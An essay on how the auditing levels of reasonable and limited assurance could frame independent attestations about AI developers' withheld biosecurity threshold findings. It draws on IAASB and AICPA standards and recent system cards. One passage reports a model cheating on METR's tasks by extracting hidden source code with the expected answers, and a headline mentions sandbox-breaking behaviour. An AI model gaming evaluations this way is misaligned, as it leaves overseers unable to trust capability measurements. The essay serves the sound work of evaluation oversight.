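# Reasonable and limited assurance in auditing as a model for attestations about withheld AI biosecurity findings

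## What problem would audit language solve for secret AI biosecurity findings?

In accounting, assurance means checking one party's claim so that others can rely on it. For example, a company publishes a figure for its carbon emissions, and an independent accountant examines the records behind it and signs a short report for investors who will never see those records. The accountant also tells them how much checking supports the conclusion, using one of two levels, reasonable assurance or limited assurance. The main international standard for claims other than past financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

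Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, compare the results with a threshold they set themselves, and announce the outcome in a "system card", the document that accompanies the release. They hold back part of the evidence, sometimes because a detailed account of what the model did well could help someone cause harm. An independent examiner could look at that evidence on the public's behalf, and might then use the accountants' terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" to tell the public how strongly they stand behind the conclusion.

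### A finding that outsiders cannot check

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. In the *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic judged that the model had reached its lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic gave the full wording of CB-2 in its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it, from design to deployment, to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of the world's leading specialists.

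Anthropic added that it held the September judgment "with some uncertainty". It then relied on that judgment when it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

A reader who wants to test the finding has little published information to work with. Epoch AI, a research institute, surveyed the biological-risk evaluations in developers' model cards. It found that outsiders could clearly interpret results only from benchmarks (question sets that a computer grades), because developers or test-makers usually publish example questions for them. For the other kinds of test, readers had too little information to tell what a given level of performance meant. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations in that survey and about half of OpenAI's.

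None of this makes the CB-2 judgment wrong. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November about the next model, Mythos 5.2, and the blogger thezvi agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But he also asked what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold, and it is awkward for a reader to have to ask that after the decision.

### What "independent experts agree" leaves out

The natural remedy is to let someone independent see the evidence. Anthropic did something like this in September for a different risk, the automation of AI research, when it reported that external testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The card's summary has no such line about the biological finding. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)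 lists three outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, but not what each one tested. Most people read a summary like this press article, although a full card can contain much more.

Suppose Anthropic had similarly written that independent experts reviewed its CB-2 finding and agreed. A reader would want to know which model they reviewed, because developers test several versions during training. According to thezvi, METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Finding little danger in a stronger version gives testers more reason to be relaxed about the weaker release. Finding little danger in a weaker version would be less reassuring, but "experts agree" could describe either case. A reader would also want to know whether the finding depends on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable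 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but only Fable has strong biology safeguards. Agreement that Fable is safe to release would be a weaker statement than agreement that the underlying model lacks the capability.

People also use "review" for work of very different depth. An expert may have read a ten-page summary over an afternoon, gone through the transcripts, or rerun the tests with better prompting. An accountant would not count some of this work as assurance. The IAASB excludes consulting and "agreed-upon procedures", in which the practitioner carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the results without an assurance conclusion. A biologist who advises a developer on how to improve its tests is a consultant in this sense, even if the biologist is independent and an expert.

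Whether an expert agrees with a finding also depends on how the threshold is worded, and that wording can change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in 2026, from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Given the same evidence, an expert could therefore agree with the finding under the new wording and reject it under the old.

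The last gap concerns how far the expert relied on the developer's word. If the developer chose the files, the expert's agreement covers only those files and rests on the developer's assurance that they omit nothing important. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what public information about AI evaluations usually fails to show: the precise test conditions, whether the results generalize, and whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. An expert with access to secret material can settle these points, but the public benefits only if the expert reports which ones they settled.

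Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing everything would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They point to other industries where auditors examine private records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already provides for both secrecy and outside scrutiny, with one section on redactions and another on external review. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of such reports, though The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one by the time of its article.

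Developers may keep biological evidence secret because publishing it could help someone cause harm. This reason is separate from ordinary commercial confidentiality and may never lapse. Other secret material can be released later. For example, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an internal test that uses 21 experimental results from seven academics. Outsiders cannot see those results because the academics have not yet published them. From here on, a "withheld finding" is one whose evidence stays secret because of the risk of harm.

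### Three parties and a claim

Suppose a developer, D, tests its model M against a published threshold T. D announces which side of T the model falls on but withholds the test questions, the transcripts, and the notes of the experts who graded them. An independent verifier, V, sees all of this evidence and issues a public statement about D's finding, called an AI-bio attestation.

In accounting terms, D is the responsible party, which answers for the thing under examination, and V is the practitioner. The third party is the intended users, the people V expects to use the report. Here they might be regulators, customers, biosecurity researchers and the general public. Under the IAASB's definition of an assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of intended users *other than the responsible party*. If V writes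 a memo that reassures only D, V has not performed an assurance engagement.

The IAASB also gives separate names to two other roles that D usually fills. The "measurer or evaluator" applies the criteria, and the "engaging party" hires the practitioner. V's independence is especially important when one company is responsible for the model, runs the tests and hires the practitioner. Current practice does little to protect that independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant access through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

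D's claim is either "M does not cross T" or "M crosses T". The IAASB calls this "subject matter information", the outcome of measuring something against criteria. Here, the thing being measured is what M can do in biology. The distinction between the capability and the claim matters because V gives a conclusion on whether D has measured M properly and reported the result fairly, and does not certify that M is harmless.

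Criteria are the benchmarks for that measurement. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A one-sentence threshold is unlikely to be complete, because the result can depend on how the test is scored. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's biology model for approved laboratories, scored 78.3% on one test of biological-risk knowledge when refusals earned no credit. The score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, on the theory that safety training may be hiding knowledge the model has. OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability on this test is 80%, so the model falls below it under the first rule and above it under the second. OpenAI kept the High classification, which is the cautious choice. A verifier who reported only that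 the model was "above the threshold" would omit the scoring rule that the result depends on.

Evidence is whatever information V uses to reach a conclusion. The IAASB separates its quantity ("sufficiency") from its quality ("appropriateness"). For example, ten thousand test runs provide a lot of evidence, but if the model's tools were switched off by mistake, that evidence is inappropriate for judging what the model can do with them.

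Before V accepts the job, the IAASB requires that V expect to have access to the evidence and that the criteria be available to the intended users. These preconditions do not require that users see the evidence. This makes the audit model attractive for withheld findings, because T can be public while the transcripts go to V alone.

A misstatement is a difference between what D reported and what D would have reported by applying the criteria properly. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be a wrong number, a misleading phrase or, under the IAASB's definition, an omission. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the users' decisions. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI corrected the system card of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, lowering its score on one biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original figure came from a run with web search switched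 on, while the models it was compared with had run without it. The 2.4-point error may be immaterial to someone deciding whether the model is broadly dangerous, but it undermines the comparison for someone ranking models. If there had been a threshold at 60%, the correction would have reversed the finding. V therefore cannot judge materiality without first deciding who the users are and what they will do with the claim.

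### Who does the measuring

The IAASB sorts engagements by who applies the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner applies them, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting claim is free from material misstatement. Here, D would test M and report the result, and V would check that report. In a direct engagement, V would test M against T and publish the outcome along with the assurance report. The phrase "AI-bio attestation" covers V's public statement in either case. The IAASB wrote its detailed requirements for attestation engagements and lets practitioners adapt them to direct ones.

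AI already has rough counterparts of both attestation and direct engagements. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* resembles an attestation engagement. METR read Anthropic's written case alongside non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is closer to a direct engagement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, put its own prompts to an OpenAI model before release and found that the model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best performers on the same test.

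On the direct route, V doesn't have to trust D's test results, but it needs the biological skill and facilities to run the tests itself. V's measurement also goes unchecked, because V made the measurement it would otherwise have checked. An outside measurement can also be misreported. SecureBio ran the GPT-6 Astra test, but the published card still contained a faulty comparison, and OpenAI later corrected the test's score.

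In an attestation engagement, both D and V check the result, but V starts from D's choices about what to test. V can reduce that dependence by rerunning a sample of D's tests. The engagement is still an attestation because V is examining D's claim. The running example is an attestation engagement unless V does the measuring itself.

### A safety claim and a danger claim

D can make a *safety claim*, that the tests do not show M crossing T, as Anthropic did for CB-2. It can instead make a *danger claim*, that they do show this, as Anthropic did in September when it judged that its model has CB-1 capabilities.

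Real announcements often leave the danger claim unclear. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biological and chemical risk. In July, Anthropic likewise treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, explaining that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold and that the exact answer matters less once the matching safeguards are in place. That was sensible, but "we treat M as if it crossed T" describes a decision about precautions, and V could confirm that D took them without learning whether M crossed T. By September the verb for CB-1 had changed from "treat" to the stronger "judge", and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether new evidence prompted the change. V should get D to commit to a specific finding before starting work.

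A safety claim rests on D not having observed a danger. D's report would look the same if D had prompted the model weakly, skipped tests or left out a bad result, so V has to search for what is missing. A danger claim can rest on a single sound demonstration, so V has to establish that the demonstration was genuine and met T, then vouch for it publicly without revealing how to repeat it.

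## What do reasonable and limited assurance mean, and how are they worded?

V and D must agree on a level of assurance before V starts checking D's claim. The level determines how much work V must do and what V can sign. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* defines reasonable and limited assurance by how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains after the practitioner's work.

### Two levels of remaining risk

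Accountants call this engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion on a claim that contains a material misstatement. For D's safety claim, it is the risk that V endorses "M does not cross T" when the criteria, properly applied, would put M over the threshold.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the IAASB requires V to reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances of the engagement". V then gives an opinion on D's measurement. In a limited assurance engagement, V reduces the risk to a level that is acceptable in the circumstances but higher than for reasonable assurance. V does less work and reports only whether anything came to V's attention that indicates a material misstatement. Limited assurance is therefore defined relative to reasonable assurance. Neither definition gives a number, because practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify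 the assurance they obtain.

Reasonable assurance is the highest level auditors offer, though a general audience may take "reasonable" to mean middling, as in a reasonable price. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents US audit firms, describes it as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". It is not absolute because practitioners test samples, use judgment, and mostly get evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. Testing an AI model for biological risks has the same limits, and a better prompt might still draw out a dangerous answer after many others have failed.

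Even for limited assurance, the IAASB requires V to plan for at least a "meaningful" level, one likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". An expert who spends an afternoon reading D's ten-page summary would probably not reach that level.

Under the IAASB's rules, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. Limited assurance therefore doesn't solve the problem of a vague threshold in an AI attestation. If T is so loosely worded that competent verifiers with the same evidence would disagree about which side of it M falls on, V cannot give assurance on the finding at either level. V could still pick out a narrower part of the claim that does have suitable criteria, such as whether D scored its tests by the published rule. V's report might then need to explain that it doesn't cover the rest.

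V can also give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance in one report. For example, V might give reasonable assurance that D ran the tests it lists and reported the scores correctly, but only limited assurance that those scores put M below T. The public would then know that V is more confident in the reported scores than in the conclusion drawn from them, as is likely to be the case for most biological findings.

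### What the verifier writes

The IAASB fixes the form of the conclusion and leaves the exact words to the practitioner. A reasonable assurance conclusion must take a positive form. If V finds no material problem, V concludes that D prepared the claim in accordance with the criteria "in all material respects". A limited assurance conclusion must convey whether V became aware, given the procedures and the evidence, of a matter that causes V to believe the claim is materially misstated. If V finds no such matter, V writes that none came to V's attention. At either level, V must modify the conclusion if V finds something wrong or cannot get the evidence.

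*Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national reissue of the current standard, gives sample wording for both kinds of assurance. For reasonable assurance, a practitioner can write, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the practitioner can write that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity has failed to comply.

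For D's safety claim, a conclusion at reasonable assurance could read:

> In our opinion, D's statement that model M does not cross threshold T is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the criteria in the appendix.

At limited assurance it could read:

> Based on the procedures described in this report and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that D's statement that model M does not cross threshold T is materially misstated under the criteria in the appendix.

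The limited version is hard to follow, partly because a safety claim is already a negative. D reports that its tests did not show a danger, and V reports that a smaller set of checks did not show D to be wrong. A journalist might shorten this to "auditors found no evidence that M is dangerous". This summary omits how little V may have checked, and it turns a conclusion about D's statement into one about the model. The limited wording is easier to follow for a danger claim because it contains one fewer "not".

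Both sentences are about D's statement, but the IAASB also lets practitioners phrase the conclusion in terms of the subject matter itself ("in our opinion, M does not cross T") or the reported result ("D's assessment of M is properly prepared under the criteria"). The first of these alternatives is the easiest wording to read, but in an attestation engagement it is also the most likely to mislead, because it sounds as if V had measured M. Wording the conclusion around D's statement makes it clear that D is responsible for the assessment. If V does this, D's statement has to accompany the report, or the report has to reproduce it or refer to a copy available to users.

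Besides the conclusion, the report must identify the level of assurance and the criteria, and summarize the work. In a limited assurance report, V must add that the procedures were less extensive than for reasonable assurance and that the assurance is "substantially lower".

According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the summary of the practitioner's work is ordinarily more detailed for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, because "nothing came to our attention" means little to a reader who doesn't know where the practitioner looked. Limited assurance about a withheld finding would therefore call for a fuller public description of V's work than reasonable assurance would, but secrecy may prevent V from publishing it.

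Under the same text, a practitioner may report with a symbol only if a written report is readily available alongside it, so a "limited assurance" badge in a system card would have to lead to V's full report. The text also says that an imprecise phrase, such as work performed "by reference to" the standard, may mislead readers.

### Why the IAASB stopped calling it "negative"

People still call the lower level "negative assurance" because of the wording of the older standard, which the IAASB approved in December 2003. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2006) reproduces that version. It called for a "positive form of expression" in a reasonable assurance engagement and a "negative form of expression" in a limited one. The 2013 revision kept "positive form" for the higher level but replaced "negative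 form" for the lower level with the description of matters coming to the practitioner's attention.

The sample conclusion for limited assurance has hardly changed since 2003. The 2003 version opens with "Based on our work described in this report", followed by the statement that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention. The newer version opens by mentioning the procedures and the evidence, then continues in the same way. But the warning that practitioners must give readers about a limited engagement has become stronger. In 2003 the phrase was "less assurance", and since 2013 it has been "substantially lower".

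The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013) explains the reasoning behind the definitions. The board received 57 comment letters on its 2011 draft. Respondents broadly supported the definitions but wanted a clearer distinction between the two levels. Some proposed "positive assurance" and "negative assurance" as official labels. Others wanted the definitions to state a degree of assurance, such as "high but not absolute" for reasonable assurance and "moderate" for limited assurance. Several complained that the difference between "acceptably low" risk and risk that is "acceptable in the circumstances" was too subtle to show what the board meant.

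The IAASB rejected the labels "positive" and "negative" because they tended to understate the assurance that a limited engagement provides. It thought users would learn more from a summary of the practitioner's procedures than from any label. It still kept "positive" for reasonable assurance because it found no better way to express what the various opinions have in common. It also rejected "high" and "moderate" because neither it nor practitioners could state precise levels of assurance across so many kinds of subject matter.

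The critics' complaint about subtlety seems right for a public audience. Someone who reads that V reduced a risk to an acceptable level doesn't learn how large the remaining risk is. The IAASB's reply works if users read the summary and can judge the procedures it describes, as an investment analyst might. It works less well for someone who sees one line in a news story, and worse still if D and V have to cut the summary for security reasons. But the objection to "moderate" would apply fully to biological findings, because it would be hard to defend using the same word for a check of a benchmark score and for a judgment about what a well-resourced team could do with a model.

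### Limited assurance covers a wide range

According to the IAASB, meaningful assurance in a limited assurance engagement can lie anywhere from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. The practitioner picks a point in that range for each engagement.

Suppose one verifier interviews D's staff for three days and checks that M's scores look plausible next to those of the previous model. Another spends two months on the same claim, regrades half of the transcripts and does almost enough work for reasonable assurance. If neither finds a problem, they can sign the same conclusion. Both must also write that their assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that limited assurance can reach *just* below it. That warning is accurate for the first verifier but understates the assurance the second obtained,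 and a reader can tell the two reports apart only by their summaries of the work.

The IAASB lists several factors that guide the choice of a point in the range: the nature of the subject, any instructions from the party that hires the practitioner, accepted practice for similar claims, the needs of the users as a group, and their expectation that the practitioner will work quickly and at low cost. For AI, verifiers have no settled practice for this kind of claim, and short testing windows before a release encourage less work.

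However, the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance users need for it to be meaningful to them. The IAASB adds that the consequences may in some cases be so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. A wrong safety claim about biological weapons looks like an obvious example. If so, V shouldn't offer limited assurance on "M does not cross T", and should decline to give a clean conclusion if it cannot reach reasonable assurance.

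Even if the standard leaves the decision to V's judgment and a limited conclusion is better than D's unsupported word, I don't think a limited conclusion is enough for the headline finding, at least when regulators or customers will rely on it to decide whether M is safe to release. An error in that decision would do the most harm. Limited assurance works better for narrower claims. For example, a researcher can use a limited assurance report to check whether D reported a benchmark score under the stated conditions, because little depends on it.

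### The American names

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own attestation standards, which use different names for the same two levels. The AICPA says these standards apply to work that doesn't have to follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, so they would probably cover a voluntary report on an AI model.

*Proposed attestation changes*, a 2026 Journal of Accountancy article by AICPA staff, explains that the standards apply in layers. AT-C 105 applies to every engagement, a section in the 200 series sets the type of service, and a section in the 300 series may add requirements for a particular subject, such as compliance with a law. The 300 series has no section for AI models, so V would work only from AT-C 105 and a general 200-series section.

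An **examination** gives reasonable assurance. The practitioner gives an opinion on either the subject matter or the responsible party's assertion (Safari Books Online, *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*). In the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, AICPA staff equate this level of assurance with that of a financial statement audit. A verifier who claims to have "examined" an AI biosecurity finding in this sense therefore claims as much assurance as the auditor of a company's accounts.

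A **review** gives limited assurance. The practitioner reports whether they are "aware of any material modifications that should be made", according to the standard as quoted in Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020). In the running example, V would write that it knows of no material modifications that D should make to its statement about M. This is easier to read than the international wording, but it suits a report full of figures better than a yes-or-no finding, because the only material modification to "M does not cross T" may be to reverse it.

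**Agreed-upon procedures** give no assurance under either the IAASB's rules or GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, which US government auditors follow. Under GAO's standards, the work is also not enough to support recommendations. V might report only that it reran 40 of D's tests and got the same result on 39. Readers would have to judge for themselves whether that supports D's claim. SecureBio's figure for how often an OpenAI model refused high-risk prompts is closer to this kind of factual finding than to a conclusion at either level of assurance, although SecureBio designed the prompts itself.

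This service suits withheld findings poorly because readers must interpret the results themselves. To do that, they need to understand the procedures, which D may be keeping secret. The service does have an advantage for AI, which is that V gives no conclusion and so cannot overstate one.

The AICPA revised all three services in 2019 and 2020 through Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAEs). SSAE 19 loosened the rules for agreed-upon procedures. Practitioners no longer have to ask the responsible party for a written assertion, the parties can develop the procedures as the work proceeds, and the practitioner can issue the report for general use. Earlier reports were restricted to the parties who had taken responsibility for the procedures, which would have ruled out a public statement.

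SSAE 21 divided examinations into two kinds, much as the IAASB separates attestation from direct engagements. The existing kind, now called an assertion-based examination (AT-C 205), requires the responsible party to make a written assertion about its own result, according to MNCPA, a Minnesota society of accountants. In the new direct examination (AT-C 206), the responsible party doesn't have to make an assertion but must still acknowledge responsibility for the underlying subject matter, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). EY's *AICPA issues new guidance* (2020) attributes the change to stakeholders who pointed out that an assertion-based examination is impossible when a company has chosen not to do the measuring itself.

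AI companies could be in that position. A small developer may have nobody who can run biological tests, and a large one may prefer to "treat" its model as crossing a threshold without committing to a finding. A direct examination would let V report on the model in both cases. But the US standards don't allow a direct review, so a verifier who does the measuring has to reach reasonable assurance or give none. The international standard allows direct engagements at either level of assurance.

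SSAE 22 made limited assurance the stated objective of a review and described the kinds of procedures a practitioner may use, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In February 2026, the AICPA proposed further changes, including one to delete the term "review evidence". The term could suggest that reviews and examinations use different kinds of evidence, when they may differ only in the amount. If the AICPA adopts the proposals, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029.

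| | International term | US term | What the report gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher level | Reasonable assurance engagement | Examination (AT-C 205 or 206) | An opinion in positive form |
| Lower level | Limited assurance engagement | Review (AT-C 210) | Whether the practitioner is aware of a material problem |
| No assurance | Agreed-upon procedures (ISRS 4400) | Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | The checks and their results, with no conclusion |
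| Someone else measures | Attestation engagement | Assertion-based examination (AT-C 205) or review (AT-C 210) | A conclusion on that party's result |
| The practitioner measures | Direct engagement | Direct examination (AT-C 206) | The practitioner's own result and a conclusion on it |

Some of these words change meaning between the columns. The AICPA uses "attestation engagement" for every service in the table, including agreed-upon procedures, and not only for those in which someone other than the practitioner does the measuring. A US accountant could therefore issue an "attestation report" on D's finding without giving any assurance. "Audit" can be ambiguous too. The Center for Audit Quality notes that when a contract calls for an "audit", the parties may agree that agreed-upon procedures are enough. An AI-bio attestation should therefore state its level of assurance explicitly, since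 readers can't determine it from the title.

### Sustainability reports as a test case

Accountants now apply both levels widely to sustainability reports, which cover subjects such as emissions and working conditions. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported such information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance on at least part of it, according to Center for Audit Quality figures in the Journal of Accountancy. A company in that group may have had only its carbon figure checked. Similarly, an AI developer could advertise assurance on a biosecurity report when V had checked only one table.

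Sustainability assurance also has its own standards. According to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*, the IAASB issued *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (ISSA 5000) in November 2024. It covers both limited and reasonable assurance. The AICPA's 2026 proposals would add separate US sections for examinations and reviews of sustainability information. Verifiers of biological findings have no comparable standards, so each would have to decide alone what a general standard requires for such findings.

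The European Union went further with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which made limited assurance compulsory for the sustainability reports of companies within its scope. Lawmakers meant this as a starting point, so the directive required the European Commission to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible and, if so, to adopt standards for it by October 2028.

The move to reasonable assurance will not happen under the current law. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to delete it, mainly to keep companies' assurance costs from rising, and the revision that the EU adopted in early 2026 left limited assurance as the lasting requirement. A government that wanted outside checks on biological findings might also plan to start with limited assurance and require reasonable assurance once verifiers had gained experience. The European case suggests that it should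 first ask whether it would accept limited assurance permanently. That may well be acceptable for a carbon figure, but it is much harder to accept for a claim that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon.

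## What work does each level take, and how much risk of error remains?

At either level, the IAASB's standard requires V to understand how D arrived at "M does not cross T", work out where that claim could be wrong, and gather evidence on those points. Reasonable assurance takes more work at each step.

### Looking for weak points

For limited assurance, V identifies the areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise and focuses its work on them. Suppose D used multiple-choice benchmarks, which a computer grades, and open-ended questions, which experts grade. V may decide that a misstatement is likely to arise in the expert grading and spend most of its time there. V doesn't have to assess how likely an error is or what would cause it. If V finds no areas where a material misstatement is likely, it still has to do enough work for its assurance to be meaningful.

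For reasonable assurance, V has to assess the risks as well as locate them. For example, the graders might have known which result D hoped for, or the scoring guide might give no credit for a nearly correct answer. V would judge how serious each problem could be and design a check for it.

Reasonable assurance also requires V to look harder at D's internal controls, which are the checks D runs on its own work, such as a rule that two experts grade every answer separately. For limited assurance, V only has to consider the process D used to prepare its claim, and it may learn about that process by asking D's staff. For reasonable assurance, V has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that D put them in place, which takes more than asking. If V plans to rely on a control, or cannot get enough evidence in any other way, it also has to test whether the control worked, for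 example by pulling fifty graded answers and checking that each has two sets of scores.

Testing controls is especially useful for a safety claim, because V has to look for what D left out. How D keeps its records determines whether its staff could have dropped a bad result without leaving a trace. V will probably have to test the controls over those records to give reasonable assurance on "M does not cross T."

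### From interviews to rerun tests

The IAASB names seven kinds of procedure that V can combine at either level.

| Procedure | What V could do with D's finding |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Interview the people who ran the tests |
| Analytical procedures | Compare M's scores with those of the previous model and with M's scores in related subjects |
| Inspection | Read the transcripts, the graders' notes and the test settings |
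| Observation | Watch D's staff run a test |
| Confirmation | Ask outside graders whether the scores in D's file are the ones they gave |
| Re-calculation | Work out the final score again from the individual grades |
| Re-performance | Rerun a sample of the tests on M |

In a limited assurance engagement, V may rely on inquiry and analytical procedures, examine fewer items, test few or no controls, and gather little or no outside evidence. Under the IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2018), an accountant who reviews financial statements relies primarily on inquiry and analytical procedures. American practice has been similar under the older version of the US attestation rules kept by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section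 101, Attest Engagements*, the practitioner in a review generally uses only inquiry and analytical procedures, while the practitioner in an examination chooses from all available procedures. *AT Section 101* explains this difference by the fact that searching and verifying generally reduce risk more, while asking and comparing generally cost less.

V can also carry out the same procedure with more or less rigor. In an analytical procedure for limited assurance, V may test only the direction of a trend, such as whether M scored at least as well as its smaller predecessor. V can use averages for a whole set of tests, and if a score looks odd, V may accept an explanation from D's staff that fits what V already knows. For reasonable assurance, V needs an expectation precise enough to reveal a material misstatement. For example, V might predict a score between 62% and 66% and investigate a result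 of 55%.

Such predictions are hard to make about AI models. An accountant can expect a delivery company's fuel bill to follow its mileage, but nobody has an equally dependable rule for how a new model will perform in biology. V is also looking for the kind of sudden jump that a trend would not predict. Under the PCAOB's rules, a practitioner who can't perform inquiry or analytical procedures must use other procedures that give equivalent assurance. V might therefore have to rerun some of D's tests even for limited assurance.

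Running tests doesn't always give a clear answer either. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

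METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. In accounting terms, METR's direct test was inconclusive, so it relied on an analytical procedure that used the developer's own figures. The conclusion may well be right, but a verifier who reached a biosecurity conclusion this way would be providing something closer to limited assurance than to reasonable assurance.

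### Which evidence counts for more

The IAASB offers rules of thumb about the reliability of evidence, all with exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when V obtains it directly, and when it exists in documents and not only in someone's memory. Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company's controls over it work well.

By these rules, an interview with one of D's testers is weak evidence that the tests were sound. A transcript from the time of the test is better, particularly if D's staff couldn't have edited it, and V's own rerun is better still. An outside grader's confirmation of the grades is also stronger evidence than D's copy of them, unless the grader lacks expertise or has a stake in the result. If V relies on work by experts D hired, the IAASB requires V to evaluate their competence and objectivity to the extent that the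 work matters to V's conclusion.

With an AI model, even V's direct evidence depends on D. For METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a version without some of its safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's testing software. A verifier in METR's position would want to confirm that it had tested the model customers would get, and that following the setup guide did not reduce the model's performance.

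### When something looks wrong

Even under limited assurance, the IAASB requires V to do more work if it learns of something that makes it believe the claim may be materially misstated. V must continue until it can conclude either that the matter is unlikely to make the claim materially misstated or that it does. V can ask D to investigate and correct the claim. If V can't settle the question, it has a scope limitation and can no longer give a clean conclusion.

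The IAASB gives examples of what should prompt more work. If the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, V may need to do more work, because the true rate could easily be over the limit. A possible error of 100 units generally wouldn't need more work if only errors of 10,000 units are material. Suppose T is a score of 80% and D reports that M scored 78%. If V regrades a few answers and finds that D's experts marked two of them too harshly, it has to find out how many others they got wrong. The same two mistakes would matter much less if M had scored 30%.

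For reasonable assurance, the equivalent duty is to revise the risk assessment and the planned work whenever new evidence contradicts the evidence behind the assessment. The two duties may lead V to do similar work on the point in question. The important difference is how likely V is to notice the problem. A verifier who regrades ten answers is less likely to find the two bad marks than one who regrades two hundred.

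### What the developer signs

V must also ask D for written representations that it has given V all the relevant information it knows of and that its claim reflects all relevant matters. A member of D's senior management would ordinarily sign them. D must date them as close as practicable to the date of V's report, but not after it, so that they cover what D learned while V was working.

Under the PCAOB's rules, the letter might also state that D has disclosed all known matters that contradict its claim. For a safety claim, this may be the most useful sentence in the letter. An executive at D could sign a statement that the company knows of no test, inside or outside the company, in which M performed at or above T. V learns nothing new about M from the signature, but D is less likely to overlook a test because someone has to ask around before signing, and hiding a test would make the signed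 statement a lie.

The IAASB treats a written representation like this letter as necessary evidence, but never as sufficient on its own, and the letter doesn't reduce the other work V has to do. V has to check it against the rest of the evidence and consider whether the signer is in a position to know. If D refuses to sign, the refusal is also evidence, and V has to reconsider D's integrity and how far it can rely on everything else D has told it.

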